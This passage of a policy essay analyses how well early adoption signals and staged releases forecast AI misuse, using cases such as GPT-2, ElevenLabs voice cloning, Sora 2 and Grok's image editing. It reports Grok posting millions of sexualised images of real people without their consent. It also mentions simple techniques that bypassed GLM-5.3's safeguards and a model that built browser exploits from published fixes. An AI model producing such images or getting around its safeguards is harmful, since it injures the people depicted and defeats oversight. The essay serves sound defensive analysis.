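| OpenAI | from 2020 | Political text and malware | Medical spam and racist role-play | AI Dungeon's players; small private trials of GPT-3 |
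| Goldstein and colleagues | January 2023 | More, larger and less detectable propaganda campaigns | Bulk articles for search engines; small gains for propagandists | OpenAI's 2022 account of misuse |
| World Economic Forum | January 2024 | Disinformation that destabilises societies | A few dozen known deceptive fakes, many campaign uses and some scams | Few known cases in the elections of 2023 |
| NCSC | January 2024 | Better phishing first, advanced attacks later | AI-written spam and phishing | Spammers' discussions on forums |
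| NCSC | May 2025 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; full automation unlikely | A state-backed campaign run mostly by an agent | Programmers' use of coding agents |

For fake pornography and role-play, the early signal was the misuse itself or something close to it, so a forecaster could have predicted them without a theory, just by looking at what early users were doing. Goldstein and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI at some point, could have learned from OpenAI's account that spammers were already trying to use GPT-3. They could not have learned from it how soon propagandists would follow, which was the question they had set out to answer.

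Early counts predicted the rest of 2024 well but predicted political advertising two years later very poorly. They covered only current users, so they left out anyone waiting for a better tool. Between the two elections, video generators improved and campaigns learned to use them.

For cyberattacks, watching ordinary criminals would have made the NCSC's May 2025 forecast worse. Members of cybercrime forums hardly discussed using AI agents to run their operations that year, even after the Claude Code campaign. Programmers were starting to let agents do their work, which was a more useful signal. To act on it, the NCSC would have had to assume that skilled attackers would soon do the same.

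### In defence of the forecasters

Most of these forecasters were not trying to predict which misuse would come first. The London workshop, for example, ranked crimes by severity. A developer may be right to prepare for a serious misuse before a common one. Suppose medical spam has a 90% chance of appearing and would do one unit of harm, while destructive malware has a 10% chance and would do 50 units. The expected harm is 0.9 units from the spam and 5 from the malware. A company that prepared for the malware may have chosen sensibly even if the spam appeared instead, though it would still need someone to deal with the spam.

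Warnings can also lead people to prevent the predicted harm. Dozens of companies signed an agreement in February 2024 to combat deceptive AI content in elections. In the month before the U.S. vote, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading politicians. The consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which probably discouraged imitators.

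Prevention probably explains only part of why there were so few AI fakes. Many of the refused requests may have been jokes, and anyone Meta refused could use an open-weight model instead. The United States had rules against deceptive automated calls long before AI could copy a voice. The large number of fakes made without AI also suggests that people who wanted to mislead voters had little need for it. The one safeguard based on such a forecast that a developer tested, OpenAI's limit on the length of texts, made little difference.

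Harm that arrives late may still vindicate a warning, but it does not make a forecast for an earlier date correct. If a deepfake decides an election in 2028, a forecast of the same harm for 2020 will still have been wrong. The campaign ads of 2026 and the Claude Code attack both came after years in which similar fears had looked exaggerated. People had warned of AI-made political deception when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, before the U.S. election of 2020, and again in 2023 and 2024. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) renewed the warning for the midterms.

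A forecast needs a date and a probability before anyone can judge it, and of the forecasts here only the NCSC's have both. Even then, one surprise proves little, because if the agency calls ten developments unlikely, about three of them should still happen.

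## What staged releases reveal about the first users

Forecasters have to guess who will use a new capability first, but a developer can find out by releasing it in stages and checking for misuse before each expansion of access. Each stage is a kind of natural experiment, because one group has the capability while everyone else waits. The experiment is rough, though, because the first group isn't random and several things often change in the same week.

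### GPT-2

OpenAI ran the first closely monitored staged release in 2019. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. Anyone could download each version once it was out, so the stages limited the size of the model but not who could use it. Four research institutions also studied the model under special agreements.

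People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI couldn't see what they did with it. It watched public forums, especially ones where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Members talked about misusing GPT-2 while it was in the news, but did so less by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Some people discussed using it for spam and phishing. OpenAI found no direct misuse, and no sign that any of them had started writing the code to do so.

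The uses OpenAI found were lawful. Programmers had built tools that completed code, corrected grammar, wrote poetry and ran games. These programmers resemble both Rogers's well-educated innovators and the hobbyists likely to adopt first, given the tool's attributes. But OpenAI's examples were mostly published papers and software, so people who kept their work private were unlikely to appear.

The lack of visible misuse is also weaker evidence about well-funded professionals than about less capable users. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into curious novices, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded professionals such as state hackers. They thought forum monitoring could often catch the first two groups but would easily miss the professionals. They also knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

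"Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models", OpenAI's November 2019 report on GPT-2, predicted more misuse once somebody offered an easy way to produce text in bulk, but could not predict when that would happen. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers seven months later. People had apparently only discussed using GPT-2 for spam, but OpenAI's 2022 account lists medical spam among the misuse of GPT-3 it caught.

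Releasing the smaller versions of the model first did help OpenAI decide whether to release the larger ones. In a test at Cornell University, people found hand-picked fake news articles from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time, and those from both larger versions about 75% of the time. A follow-up without hand-picking also found only a small difference between the two largest versions. Releasing the largest version therefore probably added little risk, and OpenAI could learn this without knowing who the users would be.

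### Voices and videos

The start-up ElevenLabs announced a public test of its voice generator on 23 January 2023, according to Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*. People could sign up quickly and copy a voice from about a minute of clean speech. Vice reports that within six days, 4chan members had posted clips in which copied celebrity voices made racist remarks. In one, an imitation of the actor Emma Watson read from *Mein Kampf*.

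ElevenLabs changed the rules on 1 February, nine days after the announcement. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reports that the company would stop letting free users create custom voices and would ban accounts reported for harmful content. Some people on 4chan said it had already banned them, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023).

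The people who made these clips were trolls, whom the popular claim leaves out. They weren't selling pornography or defrauding anyone, and they had the same reasons as hobbyists to start at once. Their clips were little help in predicting how soon callers would use copied voices to impersonate grandsons or a president.

The people who misused ElevenLabs' tool and posted the clips on 4chan may have been the first users anyone noticed rather than the first to use it. ElevenLabs said that people overwhelmingly used its technology for positive purposes, which is plausible, because legitimate uses such as audiobook narration would be unlikely to appear on 4chan. The company said it could trace any clip to the account that made it, so it could have calculated the share of accounts that had misused the tool, but it gave no figure.

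A restriction that stops the first abusers may not stop later ones. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, found that voice-copying services rarely charged more than $5 a month. That fee might deter a troll who wants to make one joke, especially if he must give his payment details. A fraudster who hopes to steal thousands of dollars would pay it, perhaps with someone else's card.

OpenAI limited access to its video generator Sora 2 by invitation when it launched the model with a social app in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025. New members could invite friends. Bill Peebles, who led the project, said the app passed a million downloads in less than five days, so the first group was fairly large. Users posted many videos of famous cartoon characters and dead celebrities. Within days OpenAI promised copyright owners more control, and in mid-October it stopped people from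 making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected.

OpenAI restricted sexual videos from the start and required users to get a living person's permission to use their likeness, but it had no such rule for historical figures. The early complaints were about what the rules allowed, so they are weak evidence of what users would have made without any rules.

### Grok's image editing, day by day

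Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. In December 2025, X let users edit pictures with Grok, including pictures that other people had posted. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. The figures below for 2 January come from an analysis reported by The Guardian, and those for 5–6 January come from Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

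| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20–22 December | More users succeed in getting bikini pictures from Grok and then making the clothes transparent |
| 24 December | Musk announces the editing feature |
| 29 December | Access to the feature becomes easier |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January | Requests reach a reported peak of 199,612 in a day |
| 5–6 January | Grok posts about 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
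| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying subscribers |
| 14 January | X says it has stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing |

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days to 30 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a 14-fold increase. People could already edit pictures for a week of the first period, so the launch of the feature doesn't explain the jump by itself. The article links the jump to Musk's post on 31 December, but the easier access introduced two days earlier may have had a delayed effect, and many people were posting New Year photographs. If X had released the feature one country at a time, it could have measured the effect of access by comparing countries that had the feature with countries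 that didn't.

Many ordinary accounts took part. The research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January (Bouchaud 2026, *Grok Unleashed*). About 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis. Only 6% showed public figures that Google's Gemini model could recognise, so most of the targets were probably private people or minor influencers.

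The heaviest users weren't all newcomers either. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the investigative group CIR, examined more than 1,600 abusive requests from a single hour on 7 January. Of the 20 most prolific accounts, six had joined X in 2025, while others were much older. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording. This looks like imitation among people who were already on X. They needed no skill, and every picture Grok posted showed other users what to type, both of which would raise q, the coefficient of imitation in the Bass model.

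Small samples could badly understate the scale. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January. That rate would give about 15,000 attempts for the day, less than a tenth of the reported peak. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale. Unlike the larger counts, its review also measured how often the requests worked. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, so the number of requests does not show how many pictures were made.

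Conger and colleagues report that the subscribers-only rule significantly reduced the number of images, which suggests that many users were not keen enough to pay. But Ding and colleagues point out that people could still use the same model free through Grok's website and apps, where outsiders could not count the images. Some of the drop on X may therefore reflect users moving to where they were harder to observe, as when MrDeepFakes closed.

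After the second restriction, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis on X but still put women in leotards. In a later test, reported in Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reporters got sexualised images from Grok with 29 of 43 prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts. Those chatbots also had users who wanted such images, so the difference in harm probably came more from safeguards and public posting than from who had adopted each product.

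### How many images, and how many victims

The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted, three million, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of these, or 65%, as sexualised, and 65% of 4.6 million is about three million.

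With a random sample this large, chance could move the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less precise because CCDH found only 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and scaled this up to about 23,000. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and the software may also have misjudged people's ages.

The definition of a sexualised image matters more than the sampling error. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual pose or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach photograph could qualify. The New York Times analysed 525,000 images with different software and estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. CCDH also counted men and children. If women made up 81%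 of its sexualised images, as they did of the people in minimal clothing in Bouchaud's sample, its figure for women would be about 53%. The Times described its estimate as conservative, so the two figures are not far apart.

CCDH didn't see the prompts, so it couldn't distinguish altered photographs of strangers from images of invented people or images users had requested of themselves. The three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number made without consent must be smaller. Later accounts omit this distinction. For example, an AI-generated summary in the OECD incident database entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* describes all three million as non-consensual.

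Bouchaud's data suggest that most requests involved other people's pictures. When users mentioned Grok in a reply, they were replying to someone else's post 97.5% of the time. That percentage includes people asking Grok ordinary questions, and a post can contain a picture of someone other than its author, so researchers can't use it to estimate the number of victims from the three million images. To do that, they would need the prompt, the original picture and some way of telling whether its subject had agreed.

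### The warning in May

The same misuse had been public for almost eight months. On 6 May 2025, Maiberg reported for 404 Media, in *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X*, that people were replying to women's photographs with the words "remove her clothes", and that Grok was posting versions showing the women in lingerie or bikinis. Dozens of users appeared to be doing this, and the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya, according to Newcombe in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*.

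The report had some effect. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* found that Grok began to refuse such requests for images posted after 7 May. But the fix was narrow or didn't last. Most of what we know about the following months comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin that relied largely on former employees. One person who worked on Grok's image generator said requests to undress someone had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

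Other warnings followed. In June, a post on X about Grok altering photographs of real women got more than 27 million views. In August, campaign groups wrote to warn that xAI was close to enabling non-consensual deepfakes on a large scale. X's safety teams repeatedly told managers that the tools could produce illegal images.

xAI was poorly organised to act on any of this. For most of 2025, its AI safety team had two or three people. Safety staff at X had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Three senior employees responsible for safety and the model's behaviour announced their departures in early December, just before the feature launched.

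The company also had reasons to leave the feature unchanged. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk was pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok, and that xAI had loosened its rules on sexual material as part of that effort. Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. Musk said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that the company immediately fixed any failures caused by hostile prompts.

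EU law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. But *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that none of X's three reports so far mentions Grok as a risk, and that one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

In xAI's defence, dozens of users is a tiny number on a network of hundreds of millions, and no curve fitted to it in May would have predicted millions of images in January. The early reports showed what kind of misuse to expect but not how much. Still, xAI could have asked what would happen if the misuse became easier and everyone on X heard about it. The company had plenty of time, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it had decided in advance how much misuse would make it stop.

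### Defenders first

Developers of the 2026 models most capable of hacking chose their first users based on what those users were likely to do, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the U.S. government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

In November, Anthropic released a successor in two forms that use the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

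These releases can't show whether criminals adopt a hacking tool before defenders do, because the developers chose who got access first. The absence of criminals among the first users therefore doesn't mean that criminals weren't interested. The releases may show whether defenders make good use of a head start.

Defenders have found many flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

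The number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, even though the percentage has held steady at 1.4%. That percentage of the 2025 total is fewer than 700 flaws, while 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. If attackers had ignored all the additional flaws, the share would have fallen to about 0.7%.

The harm may not have doubled, because an attacker may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. The figures also don't measure how many attackers used AI. The flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and recording a flaw is often the first step towards fixing it. But attackers haven't had long to exploit the flaws recorded this autumn, so the 2026 figure may still rise.

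Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI. The list marked 217 as fixed, while another 4,866 had been reported to the people who maintain the software, so about 4% had a listed fix. Some of the others may have fixes that the list doesn't yet show. If not, defenders have so far spent most of their head start finding flaws.

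### Who is missing from the first group

Choosing trustworthy users makes the first stage safer, but for the same reason the first stage reveals little about the public. Even a random group may be too small to include anyone who would misuse the tool. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would use it for fraud. If a developer admits 1,000 people at random, the probability that at least one of them would do so is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. With 30,000 people, it rises to 95%. If the developer admits only organisations it has vetted, the probability stays close to zero however many it admits.

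*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large AI models, accepts that a staged release may not reveal every use. It proposes that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, to bring in a wider range of users. The third party could also protect outside auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. It would probably choose more varied users than a developer would, but it is unlikely to choose fraudsters. Admitting some applicants by lottery would come closer to a sample of the public, although people who apply early aren't typical of the public either.

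Anthropic's two-version release offers another way to learn about the missing users. The public can ask Fable for help with hacking even if the safeguards block the request, and Anthropic can count the attempts. The count would include students and professionals with good reasons to ask, and it would miss anyone who didn't try because they expected a refusal. Anthropic could still use it to see whether demand was rising, without giving everyone the capability.

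Developers can't use a staged release to study the first users once people can download the model. Stable Diffusion's developers planned to offer the model through a hosted service before publishing its parameters, but somebody leaked the parameters 12 days after the service began, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The developers had no records of what people then made on their own computers, and Civitai's public records began only three months later.

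## Whether an adoption curve can warn of harm in time

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can continue to monitor its users, but it still has to decide what would make it stop a release. An adoption curve can help with that decision only if it is a leading indicator, meaning that it changes before the harm it is meant to predict.

Suppose a company offers voice copying and worries about callers who imitate people's relatives. It needs to count something relevant, such as accounts that try to copy a voice without the speaker's permission. It needs to choose a threshold before launch, because afterwards somebody will always find a reason to dismiss a high figure. The warning has to come early enough for the company to act, which may mean weeks ahead if engineers have to build a new safeguard. If the alarm goes off at every launch, staff will learn to ignore it. The warning also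 has to reach someone with the authority to delay the next stage of the release.

### Six signals

The criminologist Benoît Dupont told Help Net Security that analysts could monitor forums, markets and Telegram channels to work out what share of the criminal products on sale are advertised as using AI. He thinks sellers are unlikely to leave this out of their advertisements, because it helps them compete. Once the share passed certain thresholds, analysts could say with more confidence that criminal AI had moved from experiments to industry. He gave no figures for the thresholds.

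Security companies hold most of the data. Flare Systems, for example, supplied the threads that Dupont and colleagues studied. In November 2025 it was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces.

Sellers can game this signal easily. If AI helps sell a product, they have a reason to claim it falsely, and ten sellers who add "AI-powered" to their old phishing kits would raise the share without changing anything else. Dupont accepts that advertising a product doesn't mean people adopt it. Some products in his team's sample seemed unfinished, or vanished within months for lack of buyers. The signal might also have fallen in 2024, when forum members were losing interest in criminal chatbots, even though AI-written spam kept rising. Counting only products that still had customers six months after their first advertisement would be slower but harder to fake.

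Analysts could also follow a fixed group of experienced offenders. On the forum Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues found 89 accounts that had each posted about forged identities, carrying out fraud, laundering and at least one earlier stage of fraud. Half of them had been active for more than two years. Analysts would learn more from a change in how these people used AI than from a rush of questions from newcomers. That change might come late, though, since nobody on the laundering board mentioned AI until 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

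Adapter downloads are easier to study, because Civitai and similar sites publish them. People usually have to download an adapter before they can make pictures with it on their own computers, though perhaps only an hour before. Uploaders who want attention can inflate the count with a script that downloads their file a thousand times. Analysts can also miss files whose uploaders avoid attention by leaving off the tag for real people or by using an archive that isn't being watched. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, since someone can download a file once and make 10,000 pictures with it.

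Search companies know how many people look for a tool, but mostly publish relative popularity rather than counts. Website owners can see which page each visitor came from, although visitors can hide this by typing the address themselves. If a voice-copying company found that hundreds of its first visitors came from a fraud forum, it would have an early sign of possible misuse. Search data is harder to interpret because a news story sends journalists, worried parents and curious people to search for the same words as would-be users. A jump in searches is a reason to look more closely, but a poor estimate of how many people are using the tool.

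Blocked requests are probably the best signal for a model that a company runs itself, because they show people trying to misuse it before they succeed. The company holds this data and seldom publishes it. Users can reword a request until the filter misses it, so the count may fall while misuse rises. The count can also rise when no more people are attempting misuse, for example because one user tries 50 times or the filter becomes stricter. The company can correct for both by counting accounts instead of requests and by running an unchanged copy of the old filter alongside the new one. But it cannot count requests to open-weight models on other people's computers, and forum members cited privacy to each other as one reason to use those models.

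A burst of new accounts can also be a warning, and Dupont lists it among the signs of automated fraud. Social networks, email providers and AI companies each see their own sign-ups. In July 2025, a member of the forum Exploit.in advertised for a programmer to build a tool that could open hundreds or thousands of Twitter accounts a day. A platform might notice that, but it would be less likely to notice someone who bought an existing account. Another member was charging $80 each for Google accounts that included an AI subscription worth $250 a month, and a fraudster who bought one would look like an ordinary paying customer.

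Complaints to police forces, banks and consumer agencies come too late to protect the first victims, but could protect later ones if analysts saw them quickly. Dupont makes real-time access a condition for using them, which rules out the FBI's annual figures. A fraudster can suppress complaints by persuading victims to keep quiet, and a hostile group can inflate their number by filing false ones. A bank that asked every fraud victim the same few questions on the day they reported the fraud would have data much sooner than the FBI publishes its figures.

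### The same start with different ceilings

Even a perfect count of early users would leave a large gap in a forecast. If nobody adopts a tool except by copying existing users, p in the Bass equation is zero and growth follows a logistic curve:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of users, r is the growth rate while users are few, and K is the ceiling, the number who will eventually adopt. Starting from N₀ users, the solution is

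N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

Suppose two kinds of misuse each start with 100 users and grow at a rate of 0.5 a month. One will stop at 10,000 users and the other at 1 million.

| Months since launch | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 694 | 738 |
| 8 | 3,555 | 5,431 |
| 12 | 8,030 | 38,800 |
| 24 | 9,994 | 942,000 |

After four months the curves differ by 44 users, or 6%. Chance can easily move a count of 700 independent events by 26 in either direction, and real counts of misuse would be much less exact. By the time the difference is obvious, one problem is already several times as large as the other.

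The ceiling, K, affects growth only through the fraction N/K. At 700 users, that fraction is 7% for the smaller problem and 0.07% for the larger, so it hardly slows either. Growth visibly bends only as N approaches half of K, which takes about 9 months on the smaller curve and 18 on the larger. An analyst who needs the bend to estimate the ceiling must therefore wait until about half the eventual users have started.

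Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as how many people want the capability, how many victims those people can reach and which bottlenecks they face. The ceiling can also change, as it did when X made Grok's image editing easier to use.

### Eighteen false alarms

Most releases probably don't lead to serious misuse, which makes even a fairly accurate signal hard to rely on. Suppose that 10 of every 100 releases do. A signal that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest will raise 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones. Only 8 of the 26 alarms, or 31%, are right. In general, if b is the fraction of releases that lead to serious misuse, s the fraction of those that the signal catches and f the fraction of harmless releases it flags, then

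share of alarms that are right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

If serious misuse follows only one release in 100, the same signal is right about 4% of the time.

A signal that is wrong 18 times out of 26 can still be useful, because an alarm raises the estimated risk from 10% to 31% and a short pause may cause little disruption. If a pause always prevented the harm, pausing after every alarm would be worthwhile as long as the harm was more than about 3.25 times as bad as a pause. But a company that had paused 18 releases unnecessarily might not take the next alarm seriously.

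Watching more signals can increase false alarms. If six independent signals each wrongly flag 20% of harmless releases, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless release is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If the company instead required two particular signals to agree, both would flag an average of 6.4 of the 10 harmful releases and 3.6 of the 90 harmless ones. Then 64% of alarms would be right, but the company would miss nearly four harmful releases instead of two. Requiring agreement would help less with real signals because they aren't independent. The same news story can produce more searches, forum talk and advertisements within days.

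### Harms that build up and harms that don't

Adoption signals work best for harms that are frequent and individually small, and spam is the clearest case. The first thousand messages waste a few seconds each, and what the developer learns from them may prevent the next hundred million. The developer has time to choose a threshold, see whether it was sensible and change it.

Sexual images made without consent are also frequent, but the harm to each person depicted is serious, and no company should accept the first hundred victims as a way to collect data. Blocked requests are a better signal of this misuse than complaints because they let the company count failed attempts.

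For rare and severe harms, an adoption curve is nearly useless, because one competent user may be enough to cause them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Firefox has about 200 million users. If a criminal did the same, there would be only one adopter to count on the day of the attack.

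A first stage without incidents is only weak evidence against rare misuse. To rule out a misuse rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, a company would need to see no incidents among about 3 million users, and by then it would have released the model to nearly everyone it was worried about.

Monitoring can still detect an attack by such a user while it is under way, though this is different from forecasting it. An investigator who sees one account making a series of worrying requests can act without waiting for a trend, as Anthropic did when it found state-backed hackers using Claude Code.

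### A warning that needs no users

For severe harms, the existence of a capability is a more useful warning than its adoption curve. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. She calls the interval between the most advanced models and widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to this kind of adaptation, alongside efforts to control what models can do.

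Toner describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, for example by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can also start the buffer sooner by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. She argues against trying to keep such models out of everyone's hands indefinitely, which she thinks would become more intrusive and less effective as costs fell.

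Researchers can measure the buffer by how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed (proprietary) ones. The research group Epoch AI published its latest estimate for hacking in October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Its collection of estimates, *Open-weight models*, gives about three months for October 2025.

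Other groups' estimates are similar but vary somewhat. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that two open-weight models from 2026 matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, hacked about as well as a closed model from February but had the general ability of one from the previous December. CAISI therefore found a shorter gap in hacking than in general ability, the opposite of Epoch AI's result. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete.

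Some of the spread comes from the choice of date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model hadn't changed. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so an estimate made just after a release will look short.

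*How far behind are open models?* measures the number of months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each of a series of test scores. It excludes scores that no open model has reached yet. Some of those may turn out to have the longest gaps, which would make the average too short.

The next gap may differ from these. AISI, the British institute, cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026. A hospital or software company would be wise to plan for a gap at the short end of the range.

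### How one buffer was spent

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a trial of giving defenders a head start, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had now reached malicious actors. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. On this account, the head start lasted five months at most.

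Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and may have overstated how closely GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag suggests it is closer to the models of January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. If so, defenders may have more time left than Anthropic implied, although GLM-5.3 was still good enough to break into Firefox.

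Z.ai had lengthened the buffer slightly by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Abdullahi wrote in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was holding back the weights while it finished its safety work. By 17 September CAISI was describing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so the delay after the Axios report was about a month at most.

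When an open-weight equivalent arrives, it may also be much cheaper. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with a closed model of similar ability on tasks that both solved every time. The closed model cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For a criminal who could already have paid for the closed model, the lower price might matter more than the extra access.

Even when defenders have a buffer, it is hard to use well. The fixes they publish can show attackers where the flaws were, as the Firefox experiment demonstrated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Toner herself warns that a buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly increase the danger of models that everyone already has.

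A buffer also indicates only that an attack will become possible, not whether anyone wants to misuse the capability or will do so. That possibility may be reason enough for a hospital to update its software.

### From a signal to a decision

For more common harms, a developer could tie access directly to the number of attempts at misuse it counts. For example, using invented thresholds, the voice-copying company might begin with 10,000 users and count, every four weeks, the accounts that tried to copy a voice without permission.

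| Result over four weeks | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 accounts in 10,000, and no confirmed fraud | Widen access to the next group |
| 20 to 60 accounts in 10,000, or one confirmed fraud | Pause: keep existing users, admit nobody new, investigate |
| More than 60 accounts in 10,000, or several confirmed frauds | Narrow: restrict voice copying to customers whose identity the company has checked |

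The company needs to consider the number of accounts as well as the rate. Twenty accounts in 10,000 would become 2,000 in a million if later users behaved like the first ones. A rate that was tolerable in a small trial may be far too high for a public launch, so the threshold should get stricter as the group grows. The company also needs a rule for lifting restrictions, such as two clean months. Otherwise, access could switch on and off every four weeks as the count moved above and below 60.

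The time the company needs to respond determines how early the alarm has to go off. If misuse grows at a rate r, the company needs L months to act and it wants to stay below H misusers, the alarm should sound at about

H × e^(−rL)

If H is 2,000 and r is 0.5 a month, as in the logistic example, a company that can act in two months should set its alarm at about 740 misusers. Both curves reach roughly that number after four months, so the company will have to decide whether to act without knowing if the problem will stop at 10,000 people or a million. A company that needs six months would have to set its alarm at about 100, where the curves began, so it can't rely on an alarm and has to build its safeguards before launch.

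Someone has to be able to carry out the decision, and the people who make it shouldn't have bonuses that depend on growth. Once a threshold affects revenue, employees will also have a reason to redefine "misuse attempt" so that fewer accounts qualify. An outside auditor could keep the original definition and repeat the count.

The developer of an open-weight model can pause or narrow access only before publishing the parameters, because AISI points out that the developer can't withdraw the model or ban anyone afterwards. The developer could first offer the model through its own service for a few months, count the blocked requests, and then decide whether to publish. After publication, a warning can only prompt others, such as banks, platforms and the police, to act. Government review may not help, since The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced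 models had not so far covered open ones.

### A test on past releases

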